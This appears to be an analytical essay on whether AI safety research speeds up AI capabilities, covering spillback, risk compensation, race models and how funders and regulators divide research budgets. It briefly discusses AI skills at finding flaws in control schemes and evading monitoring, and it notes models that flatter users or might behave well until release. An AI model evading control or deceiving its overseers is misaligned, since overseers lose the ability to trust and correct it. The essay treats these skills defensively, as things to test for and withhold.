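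Forethought acknowledges that its rules might miss a dangerous ability, and that somebody could retrain a permitted model into a prohibited one. It thinks governments could still enforce the rules without a precise definition, as they do with financial fraud. But fraud is usually deliberate, while a company improving a model's reasoning about policy could accidentally make it better at AI research too. The rules therefore work only if such skills are reasonably separate.

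### The case against

A critic argued in 2026 that accelerating selected capabilities is a bad bet, though not certain to do harm. AI systems are bad at AI research and safety research for many of the same reasons. They judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy concepts and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Reducing any of these weaknesses would probably speed up both fields.

Methods also spread from one skill to another. The "think step by step" prompt, for example, seemed harmless but helped lead to reasoning models. Even a method that improved only philosophical reasoning might improve other skills if somebody changed the training data.

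Faster AI progress would also hurt work that needs calendar time, such as persuading a legislature to support a pause or building tools to verify how companies use their chips. Smarter AI may not help much in persuading a legislature, and the laboratories would have the best models and could use them to lobby against a pause.

The critic's last objection is that the main obstacle to a handover may be trust rather than skill. Even an AI that is brilliant at alignment research can't be left to work unsupervised if nobody can tell whether it is honest, and current models still flatter users and sometimes depart from their guidelines. Work on making models trustworthy might therefore do as much to enable a handover as work on their research skill, with less spillback.

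That objection is strong against Greenblatt and Stastny, who mostly assume that scheming has been dealt with separately. A respondent who builds datasets for conceptual reasoning replied that current models are aligned well enough for ordinary capability gains to make them more helpful. The respondent finds Claude Opus 5.5 much more useful for empirical alignment work than Opus 4.1. This is a fair answer for work that people can check, but in a full handover people would no longer check most of the work.

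Trust also determines how much transfer a funder can tolerate. With Gan's timing, making safety research 1% faster throughout lowers the hazard by about 1.34%, and making AI development 1% faster raises it by 0.84%. Suppose conceptual work by AI systems could supply a fifth of safety progress, and a project makes that work 10% more productive. Safety research then goes 2% faster, which lowers the hazard by 2.7%. The project could therefore speed up AI development by up to 3.2% before it raised the hazard overall. If people trust only a tenth of the AI systems' work enough to use it, that limit falls to about 0.32%.

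### Evidence on transfer between skills

The critic worries about transfer from conceptual reasoning to AI research, but the available evidence is mostly about transfer from mathematics and coding to conceptual reasoning. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) compares models' ratings of critiques with experts' ratings. The critiques address positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects. More capable models generally did better. GPT-5 had an error of 0.080 and the older GPT-4o 0.146, while random guessing gave 0.173. The error reflects how often a model ranked two critiques in the wrong order, with more weight on worse mistakes.

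However, "thinking" modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, barely helped. In ten comparisons of similar models with and without thinking, the thinking version did better in six, worse in three and the same in one, and every difference was small relative to the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, conceptual skills are partly separate from mathematical and coding skills, but training on philosophy could still improve AI research.

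*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines three tests into one score. Judging arguments counts for 60% and decision theory questions for 20%. The remaining 20% measures consistency, for example whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Claude Fable 5 scored lower, although it was Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, so the index doesn't simply measure general ability.

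Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the main test to start saturating within about a year. So companies already seem to be improving this skill, whether or not they intend to. Anthropic also collaborated on the index, so at least one leading developer is paying attention to it. A project may just bring forward gains that were coming anyway, at least in judging arguments. Producing good new arguments could take longer.

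There is better evidence that small projects can improve the skill. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on a few hundred expert ratings of critiques. This closed about half of the gap between it and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 on critiques it hadn't seen. A longer run with only 262 critiques cut the model's error from 0.111 to 0.053. In one test set, the untrained model gave 29% of the very weak AI-written critiques a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, while the trained model scored none of them that high.

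The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't merely memorised their wording. But *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports no tests of the model's general ability or its skill at AI research, so it can't show that the gain was selective. The method also isn't specific to philosophy, so a company with expert ratings of machine learning proposals could use it to train a model to judge such proposals.

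According to the respondent, a new training technique can be applied to every skill, whereas a dataset of graded arguments about ethics or recorded conversations between philosophers is hard to use for anything else. The respondent adds that capability researchers often turn down philosophy data because it is too far from what customers want, and reports that training on one kind of task usually doesn't generalise far, at least at smaller scales.

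The respondent also accepts exceptions, including training models to follow instructions and to reason at greater length. Those two changed the whole industry, so the usual case is not very reassuring. But if general techniques are the main danger, a funder can avoid paying for them. The respondent considers them poor projects anyway, because laboratories already work so hard on general ability that they would probably find the same techniques.

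### Three beliefs that seem to conflict

The critic thinks supporters hold three beliefs that are hard to reconcile. Supporters say that improving conceptual reasoning is tractable because companies neglect it, and they admit that this skill overlaps with general capability. They also say that outsiders can't speed up AI much because the easy capability gains are gone. But if easy gains remain in a skill that AI research needs, some easy capability gains remain too.

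The respondent accepts a version of all three beliefs but denies a stronger form of the second, that the easy gains are in the skills that overlap with AI research ability. Suppose 70% of a model's score on philosophical problems depends on general reasoning, and 30% on habits specific to philosophy, such as noticing when an objection misses its target. Companies may have found most of the easy improvements to general reasoning, while hardly anyone has worked on the habits. Improving the habits by 10 points would raise the philosophy score by 3 points and leave AI research ability unchanged.

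The respondent compares this to teaching models Ainu, a language with few living speakers. One speaker could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without improving how they do so in English.

This reply shows only that the three beliefs can all be true. It also has a drawback, because a skill specific to philosophy helps less with the rest of safety research. Ainu is an easy case because a model can learn a language without learning anything new to say in it. Judging whether an uncertain idea deserves a month of computing is harder to separate, because safety research and AI research need nearly the same skill. The reply therefore works fairly well for ethics and the foundations of decision theory, but much less well for research judgement, which Greenblatt and Stastny's system would need for most of its work.

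Safety is even harder to separate from capability when the trait is broad. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* proposes making models more coherent, so that their understanding of human morality, for example, also influences how they write code. This is meant to keep a lab from adopting a plausible but wrong solution to alignment and noticing too late. But more coherent models would probably be better at almost everything, including AI research.

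If companies really do neglect research judgement, an outsider who improves it is also responsible for the resulting acceleration.

### Dangerous skills that companies aren't developing

The respondent worries less about AI research than about skills that would help an AI seize control and that companies have little reason to train. One such skill is finding flaws in control schemes, which monitor and restrict an untrusted AI to stop it from doing harm. Hardly anyone is trying to improve this skill, so a small project could make a large difference. Safety researchers also have a good reason to want it, since they need to find flaws in their own safeguards.

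The earlier hazard condition treats all spillback as a speed-up, so it misses this. If w is the fraction by which a project raises the hazard at a given level of capability, the condition becomes

a > v × (σt − θ) + w

As before, a is the project's addition to safety knowledge and v is the speed-up it causes. Under Gan's timing, a project with a = 0.5% and v = 0.1% adds about 0.08% to the hazard through its speed-up, so it does harm if w is more than about 0.42%. Tests of AI research ability would not detect w, so a funder has to test for it directly.

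### A higher standard of evidence

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that anyone who wants to advance AI capabilities for the sake of safety should need an overwhelming case, not just a plausible one. One reason is that money and prestige reward capability work, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. The 2026 essay *What just happened?* similarly argues that the goal of "differentially advancing alignment" is hard to tell apart from others, such as buying time for later alignment work, and that this made it easier for people in AI companies to deceive themselves and others about their motives.

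Conjecture, an AI safety company, also points out that one group can act without the agreement of the rest. Suppose ten groups consider the same harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each group would have to limit its chance of error to about 1%. This supports a much stricter standard than a group would need if it were the only one deciding. A joint review could serve the same purpose and might block fewer good projects than requiring "overwhelming" evidence, a standard nobody has defined.

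Conjecture also argues, less convincingly, that a small gain early on an exponential curve can bring catastrophe significantly closer. But if capability doubles every year, a discovery that adds 1% makes every later level arrive about five days sooner, even though the difference in capability grows over time. The discovery would have a larger effect only if it also raised the growth rate, perhaps by attracting investment. Conjecture is right, however, that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own.

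Conjecture also answers people who want to avoid overhangs, which are abilities that existing systems have but nobody has yet drawn out. Christiano, for example, has argued that leaving them hidden leads to more abrupt change later. Conjecture replies that drawing them out is the same as advancing capabilities. Its example is prompting a model to reason in steps, which a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew about for a few years before it spread widely. That delay is evidence against assuming that companies will soon find everything themselves, though companies had far less money and competition then.

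### Deciding whether to fund a project

Suppose a team wants to train models to judge arguments about AI safety. The funder can first pay for a pilot on a small open model, plus a control model that gets the same amount of training on unrelated expert ratings. Somebody outside the team then tests both models on:

- arguments about topics that were not in the training data, with ratings from different experts
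- a real safety task, such as finding the mistake in a research plan
- AI research, both with a measurable result, such as a cheaper training run, and without one, such as choosing between two proposals
- skills that would help an AI evade human control, such as finding gaps in a monitoring system

The team should repeat the pilot on a larger model, because transfer may grow with scale. It should also try its method on a small set of ratings of ordinary machine learning proposals to see whether the method is general. The funder and the team agree on the following decisions before seeing any results.

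| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Better at judging arguments, but not at the real safety task | Stop, because there is little safety output to outweigh any transfer |
| AI research improves as much as the safety task | Stop, because companies can check and use those gains more easily |
| Better at evading human control | Stop, and withhold both the data and the method |
| Little transfer, but the method works equally well on machine learning proposals | Continue with the dataset and keep the method private |
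| Better at the safety task, with no transfer found in either model | Fund the next stage and test again on a stronger model |

The last result is weaker than it looks because the tests could miss a small transfer. With 400 tasks per model, they would probably detect a rise in the success rate on AI research from 50% to 60%, but detecting a rise to 52% would take about 10,000 tasks per model. The funder should therefore ask the team to state the smallest transfer its tests could have detected, and judge whether a slightly smaller transfer would be acceptable.

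The team can publish its models' scores on the safety tasks. It should be more careful with the results on transfer, because a list of which training tasks improve AI research would be useful to any capability team. It should also keep private any examples of flaws in control schemes and any training method that works equally well on other skills.

The dataset itself is a harder case. It can protect people only if developers train on it, so at least one leading developer has to receive it. Cooper and colleagues make their main dataset available on request, so they know who has it. A funder could go further and require developers to use the data only in models that do safety research, and to report if a capability team adopts the method. Outsiders would have trouble verifying whether developers comply with either requirement, so the funder should share only data that would be worth releasing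 even if a developer used it in every model it trains.

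## Allowing for how developers respond to better safety

A safety method can lead to more hazardous AI even if nobody can reuse any part of it. Suppose a team invents a filter that catches requests for help with weapons. The filter doesn't make models more capable, but a company that installs it may release a stronger model that it would otherwise have held back. Taking more risk in response to a better safeguard is called risk compensation. A funder can look for signs of reused ideas and departing staff, but comparing models with and without the filter would not show how the company's release decisions changed.

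Evidence from motor racing suggests that drivers offset only part of the gain from safety equipment by taking more risks. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series, after it made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race went up (recounted in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). An earlier NASCAR study by Sobel and Nesbit found that drivers of safer cars took more risks, but total injuries still fell (described in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007)). An AI company has less reason to hold back than a driver does, because drivers suffer in their own crashes, while the company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

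### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled how AI developers respond to better safety in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the model into a web app, introduces it with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are as risky as before.

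The model starts from a frontier, a curve that gives the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, which earns more if no disaster happens. A safety insight shifts the frontier, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But the company can then move along the new frontier, giving up some or all of that added safety for performance. Competition encourages this, because a company that stays where it is while its rivals improve will probably lose to them. This response, called risk compensation, can also happen without rivals, especially if other people bear much of the harm and no regulator intervenes.

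Suppose, for illustration, that a system's risk of disaster is its performance multiplied by the danger per unit of performance. Companies start at a performance of 100, and each unit adds a third of a percentage point, so the risk is about 33%. An insight then halves the danger per unit.

| Companies' response | New performance | Risk of disaster | Share of the safety gain spent on performance (ρ) |
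|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 17% | 0% |
| Moderate | 150 | 25% | 50% |
| Performance doubles | 200 | 33% | 100% |
| Performance more than doubles | 240 | 40% | 140% |

The insight therefore lowers the risk if performance less than doubles, leaves it unchanged if performance doubles, and raises it if performance more than doubles. Smaller insights are easier to offset. If an insight reduces the danger per unit of performance by 10%, a rise in performance of about 11% offsets it.

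A simple contest, also made up for illustration, shows why companies might double their performance. Two companies compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability k × P, where k is the danger per unit and P is its performance. The winner keeps the prize only if there is no disaster, and the loser gets nothing. The first company therefore chooses P₁ to maximise

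P₁ / (P₁ + P₂) × (1 − k × P₁)

and the second does the same with P₂. In equilibrium both choose P = 1/(3k), so the risk k × P is one third whatever the value of k. When an insight halves k, both companies double their performance and the risk stays at 33%.

### Developers at the limit of performance

Companies can't respond in this way if they already operate at a performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose companies start at 100 and none can go above 150. Early safety insights still don't reduce the risk, because companies can raise their performance. Once the danger per unit of performance has fallen by a third, they reach 150, and every later insight lowers the risk. If the boundary had been at 100 from the start, halving the danger per unit would have halved the risk.

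Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety insights may help most when companies care little about safety, because they already push performance to the limit. Companies that are somewhat careful are holding some performance back, and a small safety insight may persuade them to use it.

The model assumes that a safety insight doesn't move the boundary, but dual-output research might move it. If the insight that halves the danger per unit also raises the boundary from 100 to 110, the risk falls to 18% instead of 17%. That loss is small compared with the safety gain that companies give up when they are far from the boundary.

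Modeling Cooperation considers a net rise in risk highly unlikely in practice. In the model, a net rise requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the competition. The group calls both assumptions "quite restrictive". However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe on technology races between states, finds that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

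Safety research can easily increase risk when the choice is between whole versions of a technology. Suppose a government can deploy a cautious weapon system with a 5% risk of disaster or a more powerful one with a 40% risk, and chooses the cautious one. Research that cuts the powerful system's risk to 20% might persuade the government to switch, which would raise the risk of disaster from 5% to 20%. If the research cut the powerful system's risk to 4% instead, switching would lower the risk. AI companies also face all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to release a model.

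### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain from releasing it, but not safe enough for society to gain. This happens because the developer weighs its profit against its own losses from a catastrophe and ignores most of the losses to everyone else.

For example, suppose a developer would gain $10 billion from releasing a system and lose $50 billion in a catastrophe. It releases the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. Society would gain $30 billion and lose $3 trillion in a catastrophe, so it benefits only if the chance is below 1%. The valley is the range from 1% to 20%, where the developer releases the system even though society doesn't benefit.

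| Chance of catastrophe before and after a safety project | What the developer does | Effect of the project on society |
|---|---|---|
| 30% to 10% | Releases a system it would have held back | Expected loss of $270 billion |
| 30% to 0.5% | Releases a system it would have held back | Expected gain of $15 billion |
| 10% to 5% | Releases the system either way | Expected gain of $150 billion |

The first project does harm even though it cuts the danger by two thirds. The third does the most good because it improves a system that the developer would have released anyway. A funder should therefore ask what developers would do with a system if the project failed.

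The valley can also appear earlier, when a company decides whether to start or continue training a model that could be dangerous even before release. The same can happen with regulators and the public, if they drop their objections once a system seems safe enough to them.

Guest and colleagues suggest licences that let a regulator block a release when the risk is more than society would accept. In the example, a regulator who enforced the 1% limit would stop the release after the first project, so the project would do no harm. Guest and colleagues also recommend strong protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so that a reckless group can't steal a system and release it. Funding such measures could make an otherwise harmful safety project worthwhile.

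### A false sense of security

A developer in the valley may know the risk exactly. Guest and colleagues treat a false sense of security as a different problem, in which people take too much risk because they believe a system is safer than it is. In one case they cite, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging the video thought it had succeeded. A more capable system might deliberately behave well until its developer released it.

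Methods that work on current systems can also make people complacent about later ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use existing alignment methods to improve its Bing chatbot. The chatbot's erratic behaviour did little harm and made more people aware of the problem, while the methods might not have worked on more capable systems. The argument is plausible but hard for a funder to use, because few people can tell in advance which failures will be harmless and instructive.

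Outside auditors can correct a mistaken belief, and researchers can say whether they expect a method to keep working as models improve. Developers can also keep a model on their own servers, which lets them restrict it if they discover a problem after release. But accurate information doesn't remove the valley. A developer who learns that the risk is 10% still gains from the release, so someone else needs the power to stop it.

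### The developer's safety budget

Greater capability can also lead a developer to give up more usefulness for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026) considers a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the values and beliefs of people worried about AI risk but can't take as long as it would like. For example, it might have a competitor a year behind and think that letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Its safety budget is the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. This budget grows as the developer becomes more capable if each further gain in capability is worth less to it than the last.

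Suppose such a developer could build a very powerful system by month 24 and its rival could by month 36. The developer wants to launch three months before the rival, so it has nine months for extra safety work. A capability result that saves two months of work has the following effects, depending on who gets it.

| Who benefits from the result | Developer could finish | Rival could finish | Developer launches | Months for extra safety work |
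|---|---|---|---|---|
| No result | Month 24 | Month 36 | Month 33 | 9 |
| Developer only | Month 22 | Month 36 | Month 33 | 11 |
| Developer fully, rival by half | Month 22 | Month 35 | Month 32 | 10 |
| Both fully | Month 22 | Month 34 | Month 31 | 9 |

If the result stays private, the developer gains two months for safety work and launches on the same date. If the rival learns the whole result, the developer gains nothing, and researchers elsewhere lose two months. Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker than it first appears, because advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

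The account also depends on the developer's motives. A company under pressure from regulators, staff or the public may choose the cheapest measures that satisfy those people, regardless of how much they reduce the risk. Extra capability could then allow more visible safety work without making a disaster less likely. Redwood Research thinks such cases are plausibly more important than simple ones in which a developer makes efficient tradeoffs.

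### When each effect should dominate

How a developer responds to a safety insight depends largely on what it holds fixed. Suppose a company's staff have bargained for safety measures that reduce a product's usefulness by up to 5%. If a new method gives twice as much protection for the same loss of usefulness, the company can keep accepting the 5% loss and double its protection. But if the company aims for a fixed level of risk, perhaps because a regulator permits that much, it can use the whole gain to improve performance.

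The effect of extra capability depends most on the size of the developer's lead and the number of rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. With few competitors, extra resources may improve safety, as UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains. Adding firms makes each one devote a larger share of its resources to speed.

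The other important factor is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study companies that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In one version of their model,

odds of avoiding a disaster = A × √(safety compute) / performance^m

performance = B × √(performance compute)

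where A and B are constants and m measures how quickly safety gets harder. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds by 2^(0.5 − 0.5m). If the odds start at 9 to 1, a 10% chance of disaster, that chance falls to about 8.5% when m is 0.5 and rises to about 11.7% when m is 1.5. Cheaper compute for everyone therefore makes identical companies safer only if m is below 1.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidizing one company. A small subsidy can reduce safety by intensifying the race, while a large enough one makes a disaster very unlikely, because the company can win easily and still spend on safety. Helping a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes things worse. The result for large subsidies assumes a fixed prize for winning. A company that kept profiting from better performance after its rivals were no longer a threat would have less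 reason to invest in safety.

A funder can include the response in the earlier hazard condition by reducing a, the project's addition to safety knowledge, by the share ρ that developers spend on performance:

(1 − ρ) × a > v × (σt − θ)

For the project with a = 0.5% and v = 0.5%, the speed-up adds 0.18% to the hazard in the case with t = 10 months, so the project passes if ρ is below 64%. With Gan's timing, the speed-up adds 0.42%, and the project passes only if ρ is below 16%. Even a project with no spillback fails if ρ is 100% or more.

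### A race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to danger while they compete. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

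The player with the most steps won a prize worth £2, far more than a round paid. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices | Approximate setback risk for an average player who wins |
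|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the averages. If the 10% group had chosen Unsafe as often as the 90% group, its setback risk would have been 5.6% instead of 6.4%, so extra risk-taking offset only about 2% of the safety gain. However, the game couldn't have shown much more compensation, because these players were close to a performance boundary. Nobody could go faster than 1.5 steps, so even if everyone in the 10% group had always chosen Unsafe, the setback risk would have reached only 10%.

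The comparison between 60% and 90% is more informative. Players in the 60% group would have had to choose Unsafe about 85% of the time to cancel the lower danger completely, but they chose it no more often than the 90% group did. Fernández Domingos and Han had also registered this comparison in advance, expecting a difference. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members differed in other ways. For example, 69% were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

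Players reacted more to each other than to the danger. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, although that result depended on the statistical model. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the planned tests had found nothing, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

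The experiment is mild evidence against complete risk compensation. It provides little evidence about the dangerous valley, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. If developers do copy each other's risks, a safety insight that leads one company to speed up could also speed up its rivals, even those that never adopted the insight.

### If safety progress depends on development

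Game theorists have also asked when companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. If the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap between capability and threshold widens.

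The firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high, they can keep to a safe pace, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Safety research favours a safe pace if it raises the threshold faster, because firms then lose less by staying within it, but it favours racing if it makes disasters less likely once firms have passed the threshold, which is risk compensation again. Faster safety progress doesn't guarantee restraint, since racing remains an equilibrium at some hazard levels even when g is almost 1.

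Joint production would break the assumption that the threshold moves independently of development. Suppose firms that race gain one unit of capability a year and the threshold rises by g = 0.4 a year. Firms that are two units above the threshold can pause for five years while safety catches up. Now suppose that half of the safety progress depends on development, so the threshold rises by 0.2 a year plus 0.2 times the leader's speed. Racing is as dangerous as before, because the threshold still rises by 0.4 a year when firms race. During a pause, however, it rises by only 0.2 a year, so the wait doubles to ten years. The speed at which firms can stay level with the threshold also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25.

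Slower safe development makes restraint less attractive. For firms that are level with each other and with the threshold, pacing together pays at least as well as racing together if

yearly hazard from racing ≥ (1 − safe speed) × n

where n is the rate at which both firms' profits grow per unit of capability when they advance together. If n is 0.1, the hazard needed rises from 6% a year to 7.5%. This extension assumes a constant hazard above the threshold and compares only the firms' joint payoffs. Somebody would have to solve the whole game again to find out when each firm would keep to the safe pace.

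Spillback would lengthen the pause further. If each unit of safety progress also adds 0.2 units to the firms' capability, the original five-year pause lasts just over six years, because their capability keeps growing while they wait. If safety also depends on development, the ten-year pause lasts twelve and a half years.

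## Dividing a research budget when spillback is uncertain

The hazard condition applies to one research line at a time, but a funder has to divide money among several, usually before anyone knows how much spillback each has. Gan, whose 18-month scenario supplied many of the earlier figures, works through such a decision for a single AI laboratory dividing its compute.

### A laboratory with three uses for its compute

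The laboratory starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator can change these shares to make a catastrophe less likely, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might then overtake the laboratory. Customers may lose only a set amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service.

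Service is worth the square root of the product of model quality and customer compute, with a small discount for later dates. Because of the square root, customers lose more from each further cut to their share of compute.

The risk figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example gave 40% as the risk under strict regulation, which Gan used as the risk after a 12-month pause. Gan also assumed that state risk is half of the total.

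If capability research keeps its 50% of compute, the service limit allows safety research to grow from 5% to 14.8%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57.7%. Spending more of the safety compute early lowers the risk further, to 51.0%. The best schedule found starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the capability range. Spending early helps because the knowledge gained protects against nearly all the later hazard, and customers lose less while the models are still weak.

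Taking the compute from capability research would reduce hazard by about 25% more per unit than taking it from customers, because researchers would also have longer to learn. But it would delay the finished system, so customers would wait longer for the compute that capability research no longer needed. If customers could use all of that compute, taking compute from them now would sacrifice less for the same reduction in hazard. If they could use none of it, the regulator should cut capability research too, to about 41% of compute, which lowers the risk from 57.7% to 54.8% when the shares stay constant.

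The answer also depends on how the laboratory divides its compute at the start. If capability research begins with more than about 64% of compute, it is the cheaper source however much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

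### When safety compute also speeds up capability

To add spillback, which Gan calls capability spillover, the model multiplies the pace of capability research by

((x + χs) / (x₀ + χs₀))^ε

where x and s are the shares of compute in capability and safety research, and x₀ and s₀ are their starting values of 50% and 5%. The number χ is the capability that a unit of safety compute yields, relative to a unit of capability compute. It plays the same part as c/d in the two-equation model. The exponent ε, set at 0.5, makes the pace rise more slowly than the compute behind it. Dividing by the starting values means that only extra safety research changes the pace, since the original forecast already includes any spillback from the first 5%.

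Gan tested χ = 0.2. Raising safety research to 14.5% at customers' expense then gives

((0.50 + 0.2 × 0.145) / (0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05))^0.5 = (0.529 / 0.510)^0.5 ≈ 1.018

so capability research goes about 1.8% faster, and the laboratory finishes about six days early. The speed-up would be 0.5% if χ were 0.05, 4.4% if it were 0.5, and 8.3% if safety compute advanced capability as much as capability compute does. If the extra 9.5 points came from capability research instead, the pace would fall by 8% with χ at 0.2 and by 10% with no spillback.

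In Gan's exercise, the regulator doesn't know which of 13 versions of safety research is true. The versions differ in how productive the research is, whether its results stay useful for stronger models, whether danger continues after the 18 months, and whether there is spillback. The regulator has to choose one fixed division of compute that stays within the service limit in all 13. Its regret in any version is the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the best fixed division it could have chosen had it known that version was true. Gan looked for the division with the smallest worst-case regret.

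If customers can use all the compute freed at the end, that division is 50% capability research, 14.5% safety research and 35.5% customers.

| | No spillback | χ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under the chosen division | 58.05% | 58.68% |
| Risk if the regulator had known | 58.05% | 53.24% |
| Regret | 0 points | 5.44 points |

Spillback therefore adds only 0.63 points of risk, while not knowing about it adds nearly nine times as much. The service limit explains the difference. Faster capability research gives customers better models sooner and frees compute for them earlier. By a rough calculation from Gan's formulas, this returns about a third of the service that customers gave up. An informed regulator would use that gain to raise safety research's share to about 19%. An uninformed regulator can't risk that, because without spillback customers would lose about 17% of their service at that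 share, well over the limit.

Uncertainty about other features hardly matters at this budget. Among the versions without spillback, regret is highest when customers can't use the freed compute, at 0.15 points. The best division stays almost the same whether or not safety research is productive, but the risk changes. With a quarter of the assumed productivity, the chosen division still leaves a 96.75% chance of catastrophe.

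The 0.63 points don't show that spillback is generally harmless, because Gan tried only one positive value of χ. The model also has only one laboratory, so spillback speeds up that laboratory's research but doesn't help rivals, who might use a published safety result without doing any safety work. And the regret comes from the regulator counting earlier AI services as a benefit it can trade for safety. A foundation that cares only about catastrophe has no service limit to relax, so it can't assume that information about spillback would be worth 5 points to it.

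### Research fields that feed one another

A research line can also matter through what it contributes to other lines. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, work out how a society should divide its scientists when each field learns from the past discoveries of others. Their answer is

shares = ρ/(ρ + λ) × β × (I + Ω/(1 + ρ/λ) + (Ω/(1 + ρ/λ))² + …)

The row β gives the direct value of progress in each field. Each row of the table Ω shows how much one field draws on every field, including itself, and I is the table for the case where fields don't draw on each other. The first term in the long bracket counts a field's direct value, the next counts its benefit to fields that draw on it, and later terms count the benefits passed on through those fields. The ratio ρ/λ measures impatience, since ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future and λ is the speed at which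 new research adds to knowledge.

In an example with invented figures, viral engineering has a direct value of 0.2 and vaccine design 0.8. Viral engineers draw 90% of what they learn from their own field and 10% from vaccine design, while vaccine designers draw half from each. A very impatient funder would give viral engineering 20% of the money, matching its direct value. That share rises to 44% when ρ/λ is 1 and to 74% when ρ/λ is 0.1, because a more patient funder gives more weight to the vaccines that later build on the engineering.

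Liu and Ma estimated such a network from citations among more than 36 million patents. Medical science, computing and semiconductors were among the most central of 131 technology classes. They found that a field's output responds to earlier discoveries in the fields it cites, but not to discoveries in the fields that cite it. Knowledge can therefore flow mostly one way, so a funder shouldn't assume that safety research helps capability research as much as capability research helps it. The size of the gains from better allocation is less certain. In the 2024 draft, the United States would gain about 8% of consumption from the best allocation. In the abstract of the 2021 version, the gain from merely matching Japan's efficiency was more than 19.6%.

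This model doesn't include harmful technologies. Donald accounts for harm by valuing research in a technology at its direct benefit plus what later researchers learn from it, minus any damage its users don't pay for. If a carbon price covers all the damage from fossil fuels, nothing is subtracted, and in the long run the rule matches Liu and Ma's.

If viral engineering causes uncompensated harm worth 0.3, its direct value falls from 0.2 to −0.1. Putting that value into the formula and dividing a fixed budget in proportion to the results gives the following shares.

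| Funder | Viral engineering's share, no unpaid harm | Share with unpaid harm of 0.3 | Harm at which funding should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient (ρ/λ = 1) | 44% | 22% | 0.47 |
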